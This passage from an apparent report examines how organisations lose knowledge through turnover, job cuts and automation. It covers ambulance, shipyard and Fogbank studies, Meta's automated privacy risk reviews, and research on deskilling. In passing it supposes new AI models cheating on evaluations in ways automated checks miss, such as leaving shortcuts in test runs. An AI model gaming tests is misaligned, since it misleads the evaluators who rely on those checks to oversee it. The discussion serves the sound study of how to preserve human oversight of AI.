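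However, experience had only a modest practical effect in Mississippi. A paramedic with 50 per cent more experience got the patient to hospital about 40 seconds sooner, on runs that averaged 36 minutes. So although the companies forgot quickly, they had fairly little to lose on this measure. David and Brachet also caution that their findings may not apply to joint work, which evaluation at an AI lab often is.

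Performance can also fall when inexperienced people join. López and Suñé recorded who worked each of 225 shifts on a production line where workers cut salted cod with mechanical saws. At first about three permanent workers ran the line, and they beat the company's standard rate by more than 20 per cent. To meet seasonal demand, the company added temporary workers with no experience, and efficiency dropped to about 80 per cent of the standard. It fell again whenever another new temporary worker joined, and recovered when the line went back to experienced staff.

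López and Suñé call this forgetting because they define forgetting as a fall in average experience. That is an odd use of the word, since the permanent workers knew as much about cutting cod as before. The effect is still a warning to a lab that is hiring fast. If a team of four experienced evaluators takes on eight beginners, its average experience falls by two-thirds that day, although nobody has left.

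Broader research on turnover has not settled the matter. Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013), in *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, note that past studies had found no consistent link between an organisation's overall level of turnover and its performance. Park and Shaw combined many such studies in a meta-analysis published the same year. They concluded that rising turnover puts performance at risk, as the British Psychological Society reports, but they found no clear relationship for dismissals. (Downsizing is a separate case.)

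### Why the estimates differ so much

Other workplaces seem to forget much more slowly than the ambulance companies. In *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, Boone and colleagues (2008) fitted learning curves to seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015) analysed 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Each year the suppliers lost more than 16 per cent of the quality gains from ordinary experience, and 13 per cent of those from deliberate improvement projects.

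The table converts the estimates to yearly figures. They are only roughly comparable, because the figure for car suppliers refers to gains in quality, while most of the others refer to a stock of experience.

| Workplace | Share left after a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty shipyards, 1990 analysis | 3 to 14% | Monthly rates in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* |
| Pizza franchises | about 5% | Earlier study cited by David and Brachet |
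| Ambulance companies | about 25% | David and Brachet |
| Liberty shipyards, archive records | about 35%, perhaps up to 100% | Thompson; the lower figure as David and Brachet cite it |
| Aircraft manufacturer | about 60% | Benkard, as David and Brachet cite him |
| Car suppliers | about 84 to 87% | Agrawal and Muthulingam |
| Architectural engineering firm | nearly all | Boone and colleagues |

Some of this spread comes from differences in data quality. Estimates of total forgetting fell when Thompson used better shipyard records and when Kleiner and his colleagues allowed for parts shortages. But David and Brachet, who could follow individual workers, found a turnover effect that company-level data had hidden. Organisations may therefore forget less than the early studies suggested, but departures may cause more of that forgetting.

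How much an organisation forgets also depends on the task. An ambulance crew's performance depends on speed, which fades faster than accuracy. Much of an engineer's output is drawings and calculations, so a successor can probably learn what was done from the file of a finished building. An evaluator also leaves code, transcripts and published system cards. But unless she deliberately recorded them, the tests she rejected and the results that worried her until she found an innocent explanation may be missing.

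These studies mostly measure the speed, cost or quality of repetitive work, and the closest equivalent in an AI lab is a routine task such as scoring 200 runs. The studies don't measure whether an organisation can still notice a kind of fault it has never seen, so they can't show how quickly a lab would lose that ability.

The best evidence for automation comes from the car suppliers. Agrawal and Muthulingam found that knowledge faded more slowly when a supplier had built it into technology than when it depended on routines or people. Gains from quality assurance, which usually means checking that products meet a standard, did not fade, whereas gains from improving a process did. A script that searches for stray passwords is a check of this kind. But a car part can stay the same for years, while new models may start to cheat in ways that leave no password behind. The script would then report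 no problems even though the models were cheating.

A tool may also be of little use without someone who understands it. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells the story of Moses Brown, a New England textile producer who had acquired a spinning machine modelled on a British design. The machine had flaws, and he did not know how to operate it. Production properly began only when Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in Britain, arrived and fixed the machine.

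### When one or two people hold most of the knowledge

The cost of a departure also depends on whether anyone else knows the same things. Software developers describe this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave suddenly (or be hit by a truck) to put a project in serious trouble. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 2016. They use a project's history to identify each file's main authors, then remove the most prolific authors one by one until more than half of the files have no author left. They found that about two-thirds of 133 popular open-source projects had a truck factor of one or two.

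The same method works for an evaluation team. Suppose five people look after ten tests, and each person can repair and interpret only some of them without help:

| Evaluator | Tests |
|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chloe | 7, 9 |
| Dev | 9, 10 |
| Eva | 10 |

If Anna leaves, nobody can look after tests 1 to 4. If Ben leaves too, the lab loses seven of its ten tests, so the truck factor is two. If Chloe, Dev and Eva leave instead, the lab loses only tests 9 and 10. Losing 60 per cent of the staff does much less damage here than losing 40 per cent, which helps to explain why turnover rates predict performance so poorly. Reducing the problem can also take little effort. If Anna teaches Eva tests 1 to 3, the lab loses four tests instead of seven when Anna and Ben leave, and the truck factor rises to three.

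This measure treats all tests as equally important, but test 4 might be the only one that covers biological weapons. It also assumes that whoever wrote a file understands it, which becomes less likely as AI models write more of the code. If a model wrote test 4 and Anna only approved it, the project's history may list her as the author even if nobody at the lab could repair it.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of an organisation forgetting how to make something is Fogbank, a classified material used in several US nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until the late 1980s. When the government later decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few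 records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. Rediscovering the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the refurbished warhead.

According to an account that Los Alamos published in 2009, engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from the surviving records and followed it, but the new material had defects. They eventually traced the problem to one of the ingredients. Modern purification removed an impurity that the old methods had left in, and Fogbank needed that impurity. The original makers had not known that it mattered and had no reason to find out, because it had always been there. The problem was therefore not simply that knowledge left with the people who held it, as the story is often told.

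So even if the agency had kept every one of those workers, or had them write a complete manual, it would not have preserved this fact. Experienced staff might have noticed sooner that something was wrong with the new batches, but they could not have named the cause from memory. Evaluation may also work for reasons that evaluators have never noticed. Suppose a lab uses software to replace the tedious step of copying passages from each transcript into a scoring sheet by hand. The evaluators may have been reading as they copied, and catching faults that nobody had listed as part of the job.

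## What research on downsizing shows, and the case of Meta's risk reviewers

The people who knew how to make Fogbank left over many years, but an AI lab that automates its evaluations could cut a third of its evaluators in one week. *A Theoretical Examination of Organizational Downsizing* (Chiravuri and Ambrose, 2002) distinguishes downsizing from resignations, normal retirements and dismissals for cause. If a planned cut destroys more knowledge than the same number of resignations, a lab that cuts its evaluation team would lose more knowledge than the turnover studies suggest. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but much less evidence.

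### Why a planned cut might do more damage

Colleagues learn from one another, so part of what a team knows depends on who talks to whom. Fisher and White (2000), in *Downsizing in a learning organization*, treated a firm as a network through which people learn. They proposed that job cuts can reduce a firm's capacity to learn by a larger proportion than they reduce its staff.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Ten evaluators form 45 pairs. If the lab dismisses three, the other seven form 21 pairs, so it loses 30 per cent of the people but 53 per cent of the pairs. Many of those pairs may hardly ever have spoken, but a few matter a great deal, such as the evaluator in the water-plant example and the engineer who will stop a run if she says to.

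Three resignations would eventually break the same 24 pairs, but probably not all at once. If the resignations come a year apart and the lab replaces each person, every newcomer has a year to learn from mostly experienced colleagues before the next resignation. After a cut, the lab usually replaces nobody, so the seven who remain immediately take over the work of three colleagues they can no longer ask about it.

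Managers may also cut the wrong people because they can't see which working relationships matter. They plan from an organisation chart, which in the invented lab would show the evaluator and the engineer in separate departments with no line between them. Chiravuri and Ambrose cite a 1989 study of General Motors in which restructuring destroyed informal networks that the company's formal operations had relied on.

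Poor handover is a less convincing reason to think cuts are worse than resignations, because resignations can be just as bad in this respect. Someone who has just lost her job has little time or motive to teach her successor, and a lab that worries about secrets may close her accounts the same day. But Galan, in *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, reviews research on people who left for rival firms, and reports that their employers struggled to predict who would go and when, and that leavers were often unwilling to share what they knew. An employer planning a cut knows the names and dates in advance, and can pay people to stay for three months and teach. *Strategic downsizing and learning organisations* describes organisations that try to limit the losses from cuts by recording what their technical and operational staff know. The lack of a handover is therefore a fault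 of badly run cuts, which a lab can avoid if it is willing to pay.

In a cut, managers can also choose who leaves and protect the people they most need. When evaluators resign, those with the best outside offers tend to go first. In the earlier example of five evaluators and ten tests, a manager who understood the tests would not dismiss Anna, the only person who looks after four of them. But if he asks for volunteers and offers a year's pay, Anna may be the first to accept, since she will easily find another job.

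Even a manager who chooses well may lose Anna afterwards. Staff who survive one cut have reason to expect another, because about two-thirds of firms that lay off employees in one year do so again the next, according to the trade publication Workforce. Some survivors will therefore look for other jobs, and in a field where skills are scarce, the most skilled will find them soonest. A lab that plans to cut three people can end up losing five, including two it meant to keep.

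The effect of job cuts depends largely on whether the work disappears too. Chiravuri and Ambrose distinguish cuts that only reduce headcount from those that also redesign the organisation. If an automated judge really can score the 200 runs, a smaller team has less to do and may cope well. If the lab dismisses three people but keeps all their work, the remaining staff will have to skip something, probably a task that nobody will miss straight away, such as a second reading of the transcripts.

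### What researchers have measured

Galan's review is the broadest review of research on what happens to knowledge when people leave. It covers 91 studies published between 2000 and 2022, and its main search found more than 3,000 articles. Of the 91 studies, 48 were qualitative, 24 were quantitative and 19 mixed the two. Most of the qualitative studies were case studies, only one of which followed an organisation over time. Among the quantitative studies, 14 used surveys and only seven used existing data. About four-fifths of the 91 were qualitative studies, surveys, or surveys combined with interviews or focus groups.

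This research therefore relies largely on what people in an organisation believed had happened to it. Their accounts are useful because only they can notice that a question which used to take five minutes now takes two days. But employees who keep their jobs after a cut may be angry and blame it for problems that existed before. They may also miss the worst losses. An evaluator who never knew that a former colleague checked for leftover passwords will not notice that the checks have stopped.

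Most of the studies reported harm, including disrupted operations, weaker routines, lost customers and design faults in new products. Galan cites Peter Massingham's 2008 study as evidence of lower performance, damaged organisational memory and lost working relationships. Massingham's 2018 study reported a reduced capacity to manage risk, which is close to what worries people about AI labs.

Some studies have also found benefits from losing staff. The same 2018 study found that the organisation's capacity to learn improved. Starke and colleagues studied an organisation where an employee whom others considered indispensable suddenly fell ill. They found no support for the idea that losing a critical person does more damage than losing someone else, and reported gains in productivity and in how employees learned. Perhaps that employee had kept the others from learning the job. Galan suggests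 that a departure can push an organisation to acquire new knowledge. Most of the research still concludes that losing critical people does the most harm.

The review can't show how often cuts cause a loss of knowledge, because Galan searched for studies of knowledge loss. A researcher who saw a company shrink without losing knowledge would have had less reason to write a paper that the search would find. The review also doesn't compare the damage per person from planned cuts with the damage from resignations, and without that comparison no one can say that cuts are worse. The ambulance study, which came closest to measuring what leavers take with them, did not separate planned cuts from resignations.

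Two statistical studies looked at downsizing itself. Mitchell Williams's *Downsizing* (2004) followed 56 listed American companies that had made large cuts in the mid-1990s. Their "intellectual capital performance", a measure of how well a company uses its knowledge and skills, appeared to fall after the cuts. The effect seemed larger in firms that depended on knowledge, as an evaluation team does, than in those that depended on physical capital. However, companies often cut jobs because they are already in trouble, so their performance might have fallen without the cuts.

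In *The effect of downsizing strategy and reorientation strategy on a learning orientation*, Farrell and Mavondo (2004) studied large Australian manufacturers. They found that downsizing was associated with less commitment to learning, less open-mindedness and less of a shared vision, while a deeper change of direction was associated with more of all three. The causation could easily run the other way, since a company that never valued learning may be quicker to dismiss the people who do it.

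Chiravuri and Ambrose also quote several surveys in which companies reported on their own cuts. In one series, 41 per cent of companies that had downsized reported an increase in productivity. In another survey, only 46 per cent had reduced their expenses over time, partly because in four cases out of five managers had to replace some of the people they had dismissed. It is hard to know whether 41 per cent is low without the same figure for companies that made no cuts.

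The rehiring is more informative, because it cost the companies money. Workforce cites a 2001 survey in which 45 per cent of companies that had laid people off since 2000 later rehired some of them full time, and 17 per cent brought some back as consultants. Some of these companies may have had more business by then. Others presumably found that they still needed what those people knew. An AI lab could also try to rehire its former evaluators, but by then they may be working for a competitor.

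### A cut that did no visible harm

The best counterexample is Scalzo's *Memory loss?* (2006), which studied a securities firm that had gone through radical change of the kind that large early-retirement offers and layoffs bring. Scalzo interviewed 16 of its managers and specialists, observed the firm at work and read its documents. The firm lost some knowledge, but this appeared to have no effect on its profitability. It kept the same ways of storing and passing on knowledge, but relied on some more than before and on others less. Scalzo credits succession planning, training, constant communication and automation with helping the firm keep its knowledge.

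Galan draws on this case and on research in the oil and gas industry to argue that standardised work suffers less when people leave. The pizza franchises are an exception, because they quickly lost what they had learned even though making pizza is highly standardised. Standardisation probably helps only if the standard is written down and people follow it.

According to several studies in Galan's review, small organisations suffer more, plausibly because each person holds a larger share of what the organisation knows. A biological-risk team of eight is probably as exposed as a small firm, even inside a frontier lab with thousands of employees.

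Profit is a poor guide to whether a company can still notice rare dangers, though. A securities firm could make money for years after losing the only person who would have recognised an unusual kind of fraud. Likewise, a lab won't lose revenue just because its evaluators have stopped finding some failure mode, at least until that failure harms someone. Scalzo's case is decent evidence that a well-managed cut need not hurt ordinary business, but we can learn little from it about safety.

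### What Meta's risk reviewers did

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds frontier AI models, provides the clearest documented case of an AI company replacing human reviewers with automated review. The reviewers assessed product risk, checking whether planned features might expose people's data, harm children or spread dangerous content. Like model evaluators, they had to work out how something new could go wrong while colleagues waited to release it, though they did not test what frontier models can do.

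Meta had a legal reason to employ risk reviewers. In 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty to settle a case over its handling of users' data with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. The settlement required strict new privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

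By the time Meta published its *Privacy Progress Update*, more than 3,000 people at the company worked mainly on privacy. Each month, experts from several departments reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices before launch. If they disagreed with a product team about a risk or its remedy, the dispute went to senior leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. Allyn and Bond (2025) report in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that under this system, no update could go out to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved it.

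Meta had already begun to turn the reviewers' knowledge into rules. In the conference talk *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, Fonarov describes how the company moved from deciding case by case to setting requirements in advance. A reviewer might once have asked whether a team had connected its product to Meta's deletion tools, and ended up looking at screenshots of tests. Now a script can check that all the relevant data can be deleted. Software checks about half of some 500 requirements this way. This is a sensible use of automation, like the script that searches a test network for leftover passwords, because probably nothing is lost when people stop inspecting screenshots.

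### The "instant decision"

In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported a change that went much further. Internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements before launching. People would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

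Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a broadcast by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta, and that people wrote the rules in advance and the system applied them so that nobody had to remember to. He nonetheless confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because when software applies a person's rule to 1,000 projects, either the person or the software can be seen as making the decisions.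 Either way, nobody with experience has looked at most of those projects individually.

The plan also took power away from the reviewers. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report from February 2025 that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. A reviewer who can't delay a launch may still see exactly what is wrong with it, so if Meta's products later do more harm, it will be difficult to tell whether the company lacked expertise or had stopped acting on its reviewers' advice.

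### The job cuts of October 2025

In October 2025 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told the risk division that he was cutting jobs there. His memo said that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results, so the company no longer needed as many people in some areas. He did not say how many jobs he was cutting. The Week's *Meta layoffs* reports more than 100 job cuts, while CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* says at least 100 people were either losing their jobs or moving to other ones. Both articles rely on the New York Times.

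A hundred people would be about 3 per cent of the 3,000 who worked mainly on privacy. But those 3,000 did many jobs, so the cut may have removed a far larger share of the people who reviewed projects. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* says that Meta also merged its Global Security & Privacy team with the data protection officer's team and the staff who prepared for new regulations, and moved some responsibilities to London. On Fisher and White's theory, this reorganisation could have broken more working relationships than the dismissals did.

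The sequence of events counts in Meta's favour. Meta wrote down its requirements first, rolled out the new process in April and May, and cut the jobs in October. For about five months, the reviewers could have spotted the system's mistakes and corrected its rules, but it is not publicly known whether Meta used them that way.

It is also uncertain how much automation caused the cut. Radical Compliance points out that the published parts of the memo refer to automated processes, not AI, and that Meta had hired far too many people in the early 2020s. On this reading, Meta improved a clumsy process and no longer needed the staff who had compensated for it. The Week cites reports of another motive, that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Managers at an AI lab could have similarly mixed motives. They may sincerely believe that an automated judge is good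 enough, and believe it more readily because the evaluators keep delaying releases.

### Who decides that a case is novel

Under every version of the process, unusual cases go to people. That only protects users if someone or something recognises that a case is unusual. Protti returned to the subject in March 2026, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, where he says that AI usually makes a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems. The published accounts describe the routing differently:

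| Account | Ordinary cases | Cases for people |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | Questionnaire and instant decision | New risks, or the product team wants advice; the product team makes the call |
| Sherman in IAPP, June 2025 | Software applies rules that people wrote | Issues that the system flags or the rules do not cover |
| Memo in The Week, October 2025 | AI reviews low-risk updates, and people audit them later | Updates with "high or novel risk" |
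| Protti, March 2026 | AI makes a first pass; experts check accuracy | The most novel and high-impact problems |

In the first version, the people making the judgement have little training for it and some incentive to get it wrong. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, but it says privacy is also a core part of how it assesses its engineers, so their incentives are at least mixed. Even a conscientious engineer may not notice a risk, and so may not ask for advice about it.

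Sherman's version relies on the system to identify what the rules don't cover. It can do this when a team's answers to the questionnaire look strange, but it will struggle when the answers look normal and the danger lies in something the questions didn't cover. Suppose a team adds a button that lets people share a conversation with a chatbot. The team gives acceptable answers to the questionnaire's questions about what data the button uses, how long Meta keeps it and whether users can delete it. An experienced reviewer might look at a mock-up of the screen and realise that many people will press the button without understanding that strangers will be able to read the conversation.

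Something like this has happened at Meta. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Meta's AI app showed users' questions, including some about medical and legal problems, on a public feed without many of those users knowing. People may well have reviewed the feature, so the case isn't evidence against the automated process.

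Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that AI is unsuited to risk review because it can only repeat patterns from past reviews. A system that learned from Meta's history would learn to approve whatever Meta had approved before. This is a serious concern, because Meta says in its own account of its privacy programme that it automates reviews by drawing on earlier reviews of similar projects. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji don't test their broader claim that AI can't identify new risks. A current model might well object to the button if it were shown the mock-up, but the process is weak because the model may never see it.

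Their evidence also weakens the case for simply bringing the human reviewers back. Most of the harms they list, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, predate the new process. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also cite reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, largely ignored employees who objected to giving minors access to such chatbots. Keeping more reviewers would not have stopped the experts from approving a dangerous policy or made Zuckerberg listen to objections.

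Audits could catch some of the cases that nobody recognised as novel, but only if they are large. Suppose the system decides 90 per cent of 1,400 projects a month, or 1,260, and 2 per cent of those, about 25, carry a serious risk that no rule covers. If auditors review a random 5 per cent, they will read 63 projects and find, on average, one of the 25. The 2 and 5 per cent are invented, and Meta has not published the real figures. Auditors may also review a project only after the feature has launched. They could find more of the risky projects by choosing ones that resemble past failures, although this would again favour risks that somebody has seen before.

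### What has happened to the quality of review

In an article of March 2026, Protti says that the new process delivers "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no error rate, count of missed risks or comparison with the old process. No independent measurement appears to have been published. The critics have no better evidence. Several of those who spoke to Allyn and Bond were current or former employees, some of them anonymous, who predicted harm but had not observed it. Like the nuclear weapon designers, those still in the job had a personal interest in being irreplaceable.

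Meta does publish figures when it has good ones, as it has for a different task, the removal of harmful posts. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* reports the company's claim that its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Such a number is much easier to produce for posts, because reviewers can take a sample, agree on which ones break the rules and count how many the system caught. A product review is a prediction about a feature that doesn't exist yet, and the harm may appear a year later or never. This is the problem of slow and patchy feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe, and it affects the software's designers as much as it affected the reviewers.

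Meta could still run a fair test by taking several hundred old projects, including some that later caused harm, and giving the original proposals to both the automated process and experienced reviewers who had not worked on them. It would then count how many harmful projects each stopped and how many harmless ones each delayed. The main difficulty would be finding projects that the system had not already learned from.

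Europe might provide a rougher comparison. According to the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, so users there may have kept more human oversight. If the new process misses important risks, more privacy failures should turn up outside the EU than inside it. But European law is stricter and Meta doesn't always launch the same products there, so a difference would not prove much.

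Further job cuts at Meta have made the effects of automating its risk reviews harder to identify. In May 2026 the company laid off about 8,000 people, or 10 per cent of its workforce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that another 7,000 were to move to new AI projects. In Logothetis's *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*, Umar Ruhi, a professor of digital transformation, calls the layoffs a mixture of real AI-driven restructuring and "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts that have other causes. If privacy failures become more common after May 2026, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the cause was the automated reviews, the loss of 100 risk staff or the layoffs and transfers affecting 15,000 other jobs.

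The audits that the FTC settlement requires may eventually produce better evidence, since the auditors can ask for records that outsiders never see. However, Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* notes that there is little precedent for how regulators view automated tools at a company under such an order.

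## Skill decay and lost apprenticeship among people who stay

A lab can lose its evaluators' skill without dismissing anyone. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained how this happens to people who monitor automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, she argued, and leave operators the tasks they could not automate, which are mostly the hard ones. Operators need more skill to take over when something has gone wrong than to run the plant by hand on an ordinary day, but automation has taken over the routine work that used to give them practice.

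Bainbridge doubted that operators could make up for this by watching closely. She wrote that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. She also noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had first learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Her paper is an argument about industrial plants and reports no measurements. It also covers three effects that a lab would have to deal with differently. Evaluators may get worse at reading transcripts for lack of practice. They may read as well as ever but stop checking because the automated judge is usually right. Newcomers may never learn the skill. In each case the lab misses a broken test, and it can't tell from the miss alone which effect caused it.

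### Experts out of practice

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded them and asked what they were thinking about. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, including those who said they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

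An evaluator's job is nearly all mental work, so this is a discouraging precedent. But Casner and his colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, and some may never have been good at navigating without a map.

The best-known evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software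 arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The patients differed a little between the two periods, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

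This was an observational study, and other things changed when the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre will probably do worse after three unusually good months. It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found eight cancers in the second period against six in the first.

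Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, looking less carefully because on other days the software was looking too. A later Norwegian trial gives this explanation some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection tool, then with one, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

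| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, but the two studies counted different things and the Polish estimate also has a wide margin of error.

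Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and since the trial ran for years, ordinary learning could have hidden some decay. Learning could also have hidden decay in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, in which unaided detection rates did not fall after a tool was introduced.

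If evaluators recover their skill after a few weeks without the automated judge, that would be only partly reassuring for a lab, because a lab that has automated its scoring will be using the judge all the time. The Polish doctors did worse during the period when they were regularly using AI.

### Skilled people who stop checking

An evaluator who trusts the judge too much can miss a problem on the first day, before her skill has had time to fade. Suppose the judge reports no shortcuts in the 200 water-plant runs, and she signs the report without opening a transcript. If a colleague later gives her the same transcripts without the judge's verdict and she spots the leftover password, she still has her skill and missed the password the first time because she trusted the judge too much.

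Her behaviour might be reasonable. If the judge is right 98 times in 100, she would spend a day checking everything to find four errors, and she has other work. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that agreeing with the software can also feel safer, because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites field experiments in which AI improved people's performance on tasks within its abilities and worsened it on tasks beyond them. People would presumably have done better to ignore the AI on the harder tasks, but they could not tell which tasks those were.

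People are also bad at noticing whether a tool is helping them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers working on their own large software projects took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 per cent figure is probably out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. Managers should therefore test whether evaluators can notice an automated judge's mistakes, rather than rely on the evaluators' own assurances.

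### Learning with the answer supplied

The evidence about newcomers is stronger because researchers have run randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for making programs do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

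The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to an evaluator's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, against one for the AI group.

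The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
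| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. But the groups were tiny and people chose how they worked, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able.

Both researchers did this work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so they had no commercial reason to look for a bad result. Still, the trial lasted about an hour and tested people minutes after they first saw the material. None of the participants needed Trio for their jobs. Most had been programming for seven years or more, so they were like experienced evaluators learning new test software, not beginners in the profession. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer tools that do whole tasks by themselves, but they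 did not test this.

The other trials Fan reviews have conflicting results. Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, found that AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions. In a supervised trial of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when it was taken away.

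Fan suggests that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. She calls this only a strong candidate explanation, because the trials randomised which tool people got, not how they used it. She also points out that records of AI use show what people produced, but not whether they could now do it without AI. Counting completed evaluations likewise doesn't show a lab whether its staff could do them without AI.

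### A robot that needed fewer hands

Newcomers can also lose the chance to learn even if they don't use AI themselves. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing surgeons and trainees at five sites for *Shadow Learning* (2019), and interviewed people at 13 more American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. The trainee starts by holding things and closing wounds, then does harder parts as the surgeon comes to trust her.

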